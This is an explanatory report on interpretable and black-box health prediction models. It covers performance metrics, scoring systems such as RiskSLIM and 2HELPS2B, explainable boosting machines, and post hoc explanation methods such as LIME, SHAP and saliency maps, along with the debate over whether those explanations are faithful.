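# Interpretable Models in Health Care and Public Health: Requirements, Safety, Accountability and Accuracy

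## Health prediction models and what it means to follow their reasoning

A health prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses recorded facts about a patient or a population to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a patient will deteriorate overnight or how many people will be hospitalized with influenza next month. Some models are short enough to work out on paper. Others contain millions of numbers, and even their builders cannot explain in ordinary terms how they produced a given prediction. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its whole calculation, from inputs to prediction. Statisticians, doctors, lawyers and regulators disagree about whether hospitals, insurers and public agencies should insist on interpretable models, and for which decisions.

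Health prediction models inform many kinds of decisions. A sepsis alert prompts staff to examine a patient who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A readmission score ranks patients by their chance of returning to hospital within 30 days of going home, so that the hospital can choose whom to follow up. An outbreak forecast estimates future cases or admissions so that a health department can plan beds, vaccine and staff. A coverage approval determines whether an insurer will pay for a procedure. Since January 2026, technology companies have reviewed such requests in six states for Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the rules in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. A doctor may also describe a case to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate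 text, and receive a suggested diagnosis.

Many of the examples below come from Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records. Epic also sells clinical decision support, which is software that advises health professionals on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Outside researchers have repeatedly tested its sepsis and readmission models.

### Inputs, targets and training

An input is a fact given to the model, such as age, blood pressure or a laboratory result. The target is the quantity developers train the model to predict. Training produces the model by working through past records in which the target is already known and adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the predictions fit. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish and Hall, 2020) identifies this process as the difference between such models and ordinary software, whose rules a programmer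 writes.

A small data set that Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, use for teaching has 1,189 records from five hospital systems. There are 11 inputs, among them age, cholesterol and type of chest pain, and the target is whether the patient has coronary artery disease. The commonest simple model for such data is logistic regression:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁

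risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is an input and each b is a weight. The second line converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights to the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. A neural network replaces the single sum with layers of sums. The results of one layer go through a simple transformation and become the inputs of the next.

The outcome a model predicts needs as much scrutiny as its inputs. Sepsis has no single decisive test, so Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counted a patient as septic when clinicians had taken a body-fluid culture and given antibiotics within a set number of hours of each other, and a score of organ function had worsened by at least two points. This definition excludes patients whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated, so a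 model can predict it accurately and still miss some cases of sepsis.

### How to measure a prediction

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will develop sepsis. A model gives each patient a risk, and staff receive an alert for everyone at 10% or above, a cut-off that statisticians call the decision threshold. The outcome might look like this:

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
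| Alert | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| No alert | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients who trigger an alert, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients who are not ill and trigger no alert, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 30 of 125, or 24%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that sensitivity and specificity start from the outcome, which nobody knows at the time of the alert, so positive predictive value matters more at the bedside. Accuracy is a poor guide when illness is rare. The model classifies 885 of these 1,000 patients correctly, while a rule that never raised an alert would classify 950 correctly and miss all 50 ill patients.

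The invented figures are close to real ones. Wong and colleagues studied the second version of Epic's sepsis model across 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. When the threshold at each site was set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to meet the definition of sepsis.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the illness is. Van Calster and colleagues examine ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, in 894 women, 49% of whom had cancer. At a 10% threshold, it flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer, a positive predictive value of 72%. Its sensitivity was 95% and its specificity 64%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would be only about 12% in the hospital above, where 5% are ill.

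Choosing a threshold also involves a judgement about harm, since a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true one. Net benefit includes this trade-off in the score. It is the share of all patients with true alerts minus t/(1−t) times the share with false alerts, where t is the threshold. For the table this gives 0.030 − 0.095 × 1/9, or about 0.019, which is equivalent to finding 19 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Alerting staff to every patient scores −0.056 and alerting them to none scores zero, so by this measure the model is worth using.

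All of this changes with the threshold, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hospital's 50 ill and 950 other patients form 47,500 pairs of one ill patient and one other, and an AUC of 0.85 means that the ill patient has the higher predicted risk in 40,375 of them.

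The AUC measures only ranking, so a model can have a high AUC even if its predicted risks are wrong. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the events occur. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 20% each, about 20 of them fall ill, and the predicted risks of all 1,000 patients add up to about 50. Van Calster and colleagues show that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, although no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery. Even without that change, the women had 23% more cancers than ADNEX predicted.

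A model nearly always performs best on its developers' own data, so it needs external validation, which means testing on patients from other places or times. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled external tests from 11 sites and found an AUC of 0.65, with single sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The readmission model's AUC was closer to Epic's own figure, at 0.70 compared with 0.73. The AUC also depends on whether stays or individual predictions are scored. At the University of Michigan, the second version of the sepsis model reached 0.82 when Wong and colleagues scored each hospital stay once, and 0.72 when they scored every prediction against the rest of the stay.

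### Interpretable models, black boxes, explanations and disclosure

Computing a model's test scores doesn't require looking inside it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) infers from this that people who still ask for an interpretation after seeing the scores must want something the scores don't measure.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for a model whose calculation people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Ordish and Hall add that this can also depend on the reader, since a statistician may understand a model that someone else with the same documents cannot. Calling a model interpretable therefore requires specifying who can follow it. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain*, specify the intended user, which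 for a bedside tool means the nurse or doctor who acts on it. Rudin doubts that one definition of interpretability could serve every field and describes a spectrum, from models in which people can see how all the variables work together to models under a light constraint, such as a rule that predicted risk cannot fall as a certain input rises.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box's prediction that a separate method produces afterwards. Padmanabhan and colleagues give the example of a patient with a risk of 15% where the average is 10%. The method might break the five-point difference into +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication. This breakdown comes from a second calculation, although it looks like the model's own working, so its faithfulness (how closely it matches what the model computed) needs checking. Rudin's case against explaining black boxes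 starts from this problem.

Disclosure means publishing facts about a model, such as its training data, intended use and test results. A company can disclose all of this about a black box without making it interpretable. The word "transparency" is used for both disclosure and interpretability, which has caused confusion. Lipton uses it to mean the opposite of a black box, which is close to interpretability. Padmanabhan and colleagues extend it to training data, population coverage and performance, which is largely disclosure. Amann and colleagues report that, where a system offers no explanations, the European Commission's expert group on AI accepts documentation of data sets and frank communication about the system's limits as ways to achieve transparency.

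### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Lipton split the idea of a followable model into three, and researchers still use the division.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and weights and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective but thinks the limits of human ability restrict how far people can disagree about it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that there is no standard protocol for testing simulatability. Its own survey counted how many multiple-choice questions about a formula's output people answered correctly.

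A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has a meaning that someone can put into words. For example, one branch of a decision tree (a series of questions that ends in a prediction) might be labelled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns against trusting such interpretations too much. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

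Algorithmic transparency originally referred to how a model is trained. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single best set of weights, even on new data. Modern neural networks have no such guarantee. The term's meaning has since shifted. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose mathematical process from input to output can be examined, which describes the finished model rather than its training.

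There is also disagreement over how the three properties relate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) holds that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton holds that a model can have one property without another, and awkward cases support Lipton's view.

### Four hard cases

A linear formula with 200 inputs involves nothing harder than multiplication, but someone who checked a prediction by hand would finish with little idea of what drove it. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle only about seven items at once, give or take two. Lipton accordingly holds that linear models with many inputs lose simulatability. He declines to call linear models, rule lists or trees interpretable because of their type alone, since a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a deep tree. The formula does keep algorithmic transparency, and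 an auditor can look up any single weight, though with 200 overlapping inputs the flu-vaccination problem will be widespread. If most of the inputs are yes-or-no diagnoses, a given patient may have only six of them, so the sum for that patient is short. Lipton makes a similar point that a tree can be enormous while the path for one case is short. The formula as a whole is therefore not an interpretable model, though it may come close for a particular patient.

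A five-item score that its owner keeps secret has the opposite problem. Anyone could add it up if the company published the points, but a doctor who receives only the total is looking at a black box. Lipton's three senses of transparency don't cover this problem, because they apply to the model regardless of who may see it. The company's own staff would find the score transparent in every sense. Such secrecy is fairly common. Epic's first sepsis model was a proprietary logistic regression, the same family as the formula above. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict re-arrest, is also secret, though far longer than five items. According to Rudin, it ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know that they are supposed to weigh this separately. The five-item score would become interpretable as soon as the company published its items and points,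 but publishing only its test results would not be enough.

A large neural network is still a black box even if its owner publishes every weight. Anyone with a computer can then reproduce its output exactly, test it on invented patients or look for errors, none of which is possible with a secret score. But no reader could say what an individual weight means, and there are far too many to work through. The newer definition in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* would arguably count this network as algorithmically transparent, since all its arithmetic is open, whereas Lipton's would not. Some participants in the discussions that Ordish and Hall convened went further and disliked the term "black box" altogether, because they thought every model is interpretable in principle to someone with enough expertise and information, which may be true but is little help to a doctor with a patient waiting.

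The short decision tree whose inputs come from a neural network is the easiest of the four to misjudge. Suppose a network reads a chest X-ray and produces a score for fluid in the lungs, and a tree recommends admission if the score exceeds 0.6 and the patient is over 65. The tree is easy to read, but the calculation starts with the image, and most of it happens in the network. Lipton's account of decomposability requires inputs that are themselves interpretable, which rules out anonymous or heavily engineered ones, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* also requires this. By the whole-calculation test, the combined system is a black box with a readable last step. That step is useful when the intermediate score has a name and a clinician can check it, here by looking at the X-ray. If the network passes on an unnamed "feature 17" instead, the tree looks interpretable but provides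 very little of the benefit of an interpretable model.

### Who wants traceable reasoning, and for what

People need different things from a model's traceable reasoning, depending on how they use it. Regulators must judge a model before it has been used on most of the patients it will affect, and Ordish and Hall think that knowing how developers trained it is likely to be key to assessing its safety and effectiveness, whatever a country's law requires. Clinicians want to know when to overrule a model. Amann and colleagues report that emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen rarely acted adequately on alerts from a system that detected cardiac arrest in phone calls faster than they did. Frequent false alarms may have reduced their trust in the system, which didn't show which words had triggered an alert. Patients want contestability, the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision with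 enough information to show that it is wrong. Medicare's six-state programme keeps the right to appeal a denied claim, according to CMS, but patients need to know the reasons for a denial to argue against it. Lipton asks that explanations meant for this purpose rest on claims that someone could show to be false and offer a way to change the decision if they are. Public-health officials have a different difficulty, because acting on a forecast can prevent the outcome it predicted. If closing schools prevents a predicted wave of infection, the official who closed them will need to show which assumptions produced the forecast.

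## How interpretable models work and how black boxes are explained afterwards

Many interpretable models in medicine are based on logistic regression, which the previous section applied to heart disease. The model adds a constant and the weighted inputs to get a total, z, which is the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds). The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts z to a risk, so a total of 0 means a risk of 50%, a total of 1 means 73% and a total of −1 means 27%. An input that adds 0.7 to the total doubles the odds, whatever the other inputs are.

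A model with 20 weights like 0.4173 is impractical to calculate by hand at a bedside. A scoring system reduces the work to adding a few whole-number points and looking up the risk for the total in a table. Doctors have used such scores for decades, and experts wrote many of them by hand. A panel chose the items and points for CHADS₂, a stroke score that *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) gives as an example. The score assigns one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and age 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke.

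### Learning the points from data

The usual way to get points from data is to fit a logistic regression and round the weights, but rounding can discard signs that matter in combination. Suppose three minor signs have weights of 0.4 and one major sign has 1.6. Rounding gives 0, 0, 0 and 2, so a patient with all three minor signs gets no points, even though their odds should be more than three times higher. Developers often avoid this by first multiplying every weight so that the largest becomes 5. This preserves the ranking of patients, but it also multiplies the log-odds by about three, so the predicted risks are no longer calibrated. A patient whose risk was 73% now has a predicted risk of 96%.

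Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, searches for the best whole-number points directly. It minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of items with non-zero points)

Here n is the number of patients, sᵢ is patient i's total including the constant, and yᵢ is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The first part is the average prediction error, which ordinary logistic regression also minimises. For a patient who goes on to have the event, a predicted risk of 90% adds 0.11 to the sum and a predicted risk of 10% adds 2.30, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The second part is a penalty of C₀ for each item in the score. If C₀ is 0.01, another item is added only if it lowers the average error by more than 0.01. The points must be whole numbers within a set range, such as −5 to 5, and a hospital can add its own conditions, such as that an earlier seizure must never lower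 the predicted risk of another.

Whole numbers make the problem much harder, because the program can no longer approach the best answer through small, continuous adjustments. Choosing six inputs out of 87 and giving each a non-zero value between −10 and 10 allows about 3 × 10¹⁶ scores. To make the search easier, RiskSLIM replaces the curved error function with a set of flat planes that touch it from below, and adds planes where the approximation is poor. Since the planes never rise above the true error, they give a lower limit on the error of any score. The program uses this limit to discard whole regions of candidates that cannot beat the best score found so far. When the error of the best score equals the lower limit, this proves that no better score exists under the same conditions. A hospital with a disappointing score then knows that its conditions are too strict and that a longer search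 would not help.

Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with several ways of rounding on six public data sets, allowing up to five items per score. RiskSLIM had the best calibration on five of the six and the best AUC on five. Only one data set was medical (mammograms), and the others included spam and poisonous mushrooms, so the comparison is better evidence about rounding than about medicine. Later methods mostly change how they search for a score or what they optimise. *FasterRisk* (2022) finds many good logistic regressions with few inputs, converts their coefficients to whole numbers and keeps all the resulting scores. It runs in minutes on a small computer. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) optimises a stand-in for the AUC instead of the logistic error and limits the number of questions a user must answer.

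### A seizure score worked by hand

Critically ill patients can have seizures with no outward sign, which only an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, will reveal. Continuous recording is expensive, so hospitals want to know who needs it and for how long. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used RiskSLIM to build a score called 2HELPS2B for this purpose. It has six items:

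| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating EEG pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent discharges on both | 1 |
| Fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| Any earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief runs of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

Suppose a patient has had a seizure before and their EEG shows discharges on one side of the brain, repeating 2.5 times a second. The patient scores one point for the history, one for the discharges and one for their frequency, for a total of three. The published risks match a logistic regression with a constant of −3, so z = −3 + 3 = 0 and the predicted risk is 50%. If brief runs of rhythmic discharges appear an hour later, the total rises to five and the risk to 88%. A doctor who learns that the earlier seizure was really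 a faint can subtract a point from the original total of three and read 27% from the table. Rudin thinks black boxes make this kind of correction difficult because nobody can tell how far a fact from outside the database should move the prediction.

The data came from 5,427 recordings of 4,772 patients. The clinical paper names three hospitals as the source, while Ustun and Rudin count 41. Struck and colleagues split the recordings into five parts, built the score on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The average AUC was 0.819, and the average gap between predicted and observed risk (the calibration error) was 2.7 percentage points. A penalised logistic regression with the same limits had a similar AUC of 0.821, but its calibration error was 8.9 points. With no limits on its weights or length, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.837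 using 21 variables. The short score's AUC was about 0.02 lower than that, but a doctor can calculate the score in their head.

In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) then validated the score externally by applying its unchanged points to 2,111 new patients at six centres. Of these patients, 22% had a seizure. The AUC was 0.804 and the calibration error was 4.0 points, within the limit of 5 that the researchers had set.

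| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Had a seizure, original patients | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| Had a seizure, new patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The score is slightly too low at two points, by the same amount in both groups. When the researchers calculated it from only the first hour of recording, excluding patients who had a seizure in that hour, the error was 4.2 points. Patients with a score of zero at that stage had about a 3% chance of a seizure over the next three days, so the paper recommends only one hour of recording for them, at least 12 hours for a score of one, and at least 24 for anything higher.

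This is good evidence by the standards of the field, with some weak points. The validation was retrospective and treated any finding that a medical record didn't mention as absent. One of its six centres, Emory, had also supplied patients for the original study, though not the same ones. Both studies relied on trained readers to recognise the EEG patterns. Anyone can follow the arithmetic, but five of the six items need a specialist to read the EEG. If a neural network supplied those items, the result would be a readable last step on top of a black box, like the case in the previous section.

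### Curves in place of points

Points suit yes-or-no findings. For a measurement such as blood pressure, where both extremes are dangerous, a single weight is wrong whatever its value. A generalised additive model gives each input a curve instead. The version in common use also allows some inputs to act in pairs:

z = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is the curve for one input and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two inputs together, which a computer can draw as a heat map. The total z becomes a risk in the same way as before. To predict, the computer looks up one value on each curve and surface and adds them. Suppose that the constant is −2.0, the patient's age contributes +0.6, blood pressure +0.9, and the two together a further +0.3. Then z = −0.2 and the risk is 45%. Those contributions are the model's actual calculation, so nobody needs a second method to estimate them.

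The best-known way of learning the curves is the explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as free software. "Boosting" means building a model from many small corrections, each aimed at the errors that remain. Training goes as follows:

1. The program sorts the values of each input into bins, with about the same number of patients in each.
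2. It starts with one prediction for everybody. If 12.5% of patients had the event, that is a log-odds of −1.95.
3. It works out how far each prediction is from what happened, and fits a very small decision tree to these errors using the first input only. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output, perhaps a hundredth, to that input's curve.
4. It recalculates the errors and does the same with the second input, then the third, and returns to the first after the last. This can go on for thousands of rounds, until predictions on patients set aside for checking stop improving.
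5. It adds up all the small trees for each input, which gives one curve per input.
6. It freezes the curves, ranks the possible pairs by how well each would reduce the remaining error, and trains surfaces for the best few in the same way.
7. It shifts each curve and surface so that its average is zero, and moves the difference into the constant.

Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021) explain in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* why the third step restricts each tree to one input. A tree that could use two might learn a combination of them, and nobody could then draw each input's effect on its own. The slow rotation keeps the curves for two related inputs, such as weight and waist size, from depending on which input came first. Freezing the curves before adding pairs, a step Caruana (2020) describes, means that the surfaces fit only what the curves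 couldn't explain. Without the final shift, two people could give different accounts of the same model, because adding 1 to the age curve and subtracting 1 from the constant changes no prediction. According to InterpretML's documentation page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the software's default since February 2024 no longer follows a strict rotation, and the new procedure may produce different curves from the same data.

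In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) trained such a model to predict where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. One curve lowered the predicted chance of sliding where groundwater was less than 0.7 metres deep, although shallow groundwater makes sliding more likely. The model had too little data at that depth. Only 21 training sites had such shallow water, and only two of them had slid, perhaps because of soil type, which the model didn't include. The researchers redrew this and other implausible parts by hand, which reduced accuracy by 4 to 5%. They could do this because the curves are the model. But a curve that shows exactly how the model works can still be wrong about the ground, and an engineer who didn't already know the physics might have concluded that shallow groundwater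 makes sliding less likely.

The curves are also uncertain, which a plain plot doesn't show. Developers usually estimate this uncertainty by retraining the model on many random samples of the data, which also makes the curves smoother (*Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*, 2023). In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) object that retraining takes so much computing that it is hard to know which inputs matter. They average the small trees instead of summing them, which lets them derive the uncertainty mathematically.

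The other limit on reading these models is their size. In *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble (2023) trained a model on some of the records of 1,822 patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, and tested it on the rest. The model had a curve for each of its 369 inputs, plus ten surfaces drawn as heat maps, which is more than anyone will study. A further step that penalises each term cut the 379 terms to 19 with almost no change in error. The shorter model is still harder to read than its length suggests, because all ten surfaces remain and all include the time of the disease's onset, whose own curve was removed. A reader has to combine ten heat maps to see how onset time affects the prediction for one patient.

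### Rules, concepts and prototypes

Decision trees and rule lists check conditions instead of adding up points. A rule list is a chain of "if … then … else if" statements, and the first one that fits a person decides the prediction. Rudin's example predicts re-arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, otherwise for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, otherwise for anyone with more than three, and predicts no arrest for everybody else. Older methods add conditions one at a time and then prune those that don't help, without searching for the best list as a whole, so they may end up with 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS, the program that produced this list, minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule, much as RiskSLIM penalises each item, and it proved in under a minute that no list scored better on the Florida data. Readers need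 to take the rules in order, because the third applies only to people with more than three offences who fit neither of the first two.

Interpretable models for images need a different design, because a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first estimates features that people have names for, such as an irregular edge on a lump, and then bases its prediction on them. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) includes this design among its alternatives to black boxes. A prototype model compares parts of the new image with parts of images it has learned from and adds up the similarities. In the Quanta Magazine interview *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, Rudin likens this to a doctor remembering a similar patient from 20 years ago, and describes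 models of this type for mammograms and EEGs. A radiologist can look at both images and judge whether they are alike, but cannot follow how the network measured the similarity or, in a concept bottleneck model, how it decided that an edge was irregular. Both designs are therefore still black boxes by the whole-calculation test, although each produces an intermediate result that a person can check.

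### Three ways to explain a black box

Post hoc methods leave the black box as it is and study it from outside, or from its internal numbers. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), builds a simple model that imitates the black box near one patient. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record, obtains the black box's prediction for each, gives more importance to the copies that resemble the patient most, and fits a short linear formula to the results:

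minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a charge for the length of g

Each z is now an altered copy, f is the black box, g is the simple formula and π is the weight given to that copy. The method resembles fitting a scoring system, except that the target is the black box's output instead of what happened to patients. LIME can therefore describe a model accurately even when that model predicts patients' outcomes badly.

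LIME's explanation depends on how close the copies are to the patient. Suppose a black box gives a 5% risk of infection below 38.0°C and 25% at or above that temperature, and a patient's temperature is 37.6°C. If the copies stay within 0.3 degrees of the patient, all have a risk of 5% and LIME gives temperature a weight of zero. If they range over two degrees, temperature gets a clearly positive weight. Each weight is correct for its own range, and nothing in the patient's record determines which range to use.

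A Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. In a model the players are the inputs, and the result is the difference between this patient's predicted risk and an average one. Lundberg and Lee adapted the idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and their software, SHAP, is now a standard tool. With two inputs the calculation fits on an envelope. Take a black box that uses only fever and low blood pressure:

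| | Normal blood pressure | Low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No fever | 4% | 10% |
| Fever | 8% | 38% |

The patient has both, so the prediction is 38%. Assume that half of all patients have a fever, half have low blood pressure, and the two are unrelated. With nothing known about the patient, the average prediction is (4 + 10 + 8 + 38) / 4 = 15%. If only the fever is known, it is (8 + 38) / 2 = 23%, and if only the low blood pressure is known, (10 + 38) / 2 = 24%. The order in which the facts arrive matters:

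- If fever comes first, it adds 23 − 15 = 8 points, and low blood pressure then adds 38 − 23 = 15.
- If low blood pressure comes first, it adds 24 − 15 = 9 points, and fever then adds 38 − 24 = 14.

An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders, which is 11 points for fever and 12 for low blood pressure. These add up to 23 points, the gap between 15% and 38%. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software usually uses a faster method or samples the orders.

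The result is exact but easy to misread. Someone who sees "+11 for fever" may conclude that bringing the fever down would lower the predicted risk to 27%, but the table shows that it would fall to 10%. The high risk comes from the combination of the two signs, which the Shapley value splits between them. A generalised additive model would have shown the combination as a separate surface. The values also depend on the comparison, and become 16 and 18 when measured against a patient with neither sign instead of the average patient.

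Saliency maps are the usual explanation for images. The simplest kind measures how much the network's score for, say, pneumonia would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixels with the largest effect. Other kinds smooth this calculation or combine it with signals from inside the network. The result is a heat map over the X-ray. Rudin objects that the map shows where the network is sensitive but not what it does with that part of the image. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same, although the husky map would have been convincing on its own.

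### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin has a more general objection to all these methods. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first and that people can understand. If the explanation matched the black box in every case, the hospital could use it to make predictions and would not need the black box. So if the black box is needed, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. Rudin adds that an explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one patient in ten, and since nobody knows which one, doctors cannot rely on it for any of them. A hospital that finds a fault also has to investigate two models instead of one.

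A formula can also match a model's outputs without working the same way. Age and criminal record are related to race in American data, so a formula based on race could imitate a re-arrest model that never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, the secret court score from the previous section, when its reporters fitted a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She prefers to call such formulas "summaries of predictions", an accurate term that doesn't imply they show how a model works.

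The first step of the argument is sound, but it supports a weaker claim than the slogan. An understandable imitation of a black box must differ from it at least once, but the argument doesn't establish how often, by how much, or whether it differs for the patient in question. It also covers only explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. The statement "without the fever, this model would give 10%" is exactly true of the example above, though nobody could use it to replace the model. The 90% figure is open to a similar reply. Doctors manage with tests that are wrong one time in ten because they know the error rate and can order a second test. Nobody has measured the error rate of most explanations, which seems a stronger objection than the logical one.

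### What happened when researchers tested explanations

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps are faithful by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. For two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, the maps barely changed even after the upper layers had become random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without having learned anything. A doctor who saw a lung lesion outlined in such a map could wrongly conclude that the network had detected it.

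Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM did respond to the random weights, so the experiment is evidence against particular methods, not saliency maps in general. Passing the test does not prove that a map is faithful to the model, because Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that maps of meaningless noise can do well on it. Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. Every method failed at least one of their checks, which included whether the maps found the abnormality, changed with random weights and stayed stable when the network was retrained.

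Explanation methods for tabular data often contradict one another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to the same predictions. They compared which inputs each method ranked highest, in what order, and whether each input raised or lowered the prediction. The methods often disagreed on all three. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had seen such disagreements in their own work, and few had a principled way of deciding which method to believe.

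The fever example suggests that explanations can differ without most of them being false. Fever added 11 points to the same prediction when the patient was compared with the average patient and 16 when compared with a healthy one, while removing the fever lowered the risk by 28. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) reached a similar conclusion. It shows mathematically that LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods all fit a simple function to the black box, but over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of error. No method can be the best for every neighbourhood. This helps a researcher choose a method, but it doesn't much help a nurse whose screen shows one set of coloured bars without stating what they measure.

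### Whether an approximate explanation is still worth having

Defenders of post hoc methods reply that an explanation can be useful without being complete, and there is good evidence for this when the user is a developer looking for faults. Before their work with boosting machines, Hsiao's group had built a black box in which stronger shaking made sideways sliding less likely, the reverse of what physics predicts. Hsiao and colleagues cite SHAP and LIME as ways to find such errors, but point out that neither can correct them. Rudin concedes that either an interpretable model or an explained one would have revealed that a network had picked up the word "portable" printed on X-rays. A misleading explanation wastes only a little of a developer's time, because the developer's next step is to check it, but a clinician deciding about one patient has no such step. Trials would have to establish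 whether explanations help clinicians in practice.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) narrowed what defenders of post hoc explanations can claim. It covers methods whose contributions add up to the prediction, including SHAP. It proves that for reasonably flexible models, these contributions can be no better than guessing at telling whether the prediction would rise or fall if an input changed. The paper recommends deciding on the exact question and then running altered cases through the model itself, as in reading 10% from the table above. Many researchers, including Bektaş and Gönen, now share Rudin's preference for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, though they still call post hoc explanations useful. Rudin's claim that hospitals would lose little or no accuracy by using interpretable models needs separate evidence.

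Rudin's case against the faithfulness of models that imitate a black box mostly holds, but her opponents can still answer single questions about a black box and check the answers. Those answers are useful but cover few cases. The six yes-or-no items in 2HELPS2B allow 64 combinations, and a committee could review the predictions for all of them in a morning. Forty such items allow about a trillion combinations, and each direct test of a black box checks only one.

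## The safety argument that visible reasoning exposes errors before they do harm

The safety argument for interpretable models has four premises:

1. Models learn shortcuts, which are patterns that predict well in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use, and ordinary tests don't catch them.
2. An interpretable model makes its shortcuts visible.
3. Reviewers who see a shortcut will recognise it as an error.
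4. They can then correct it without causing new errors.

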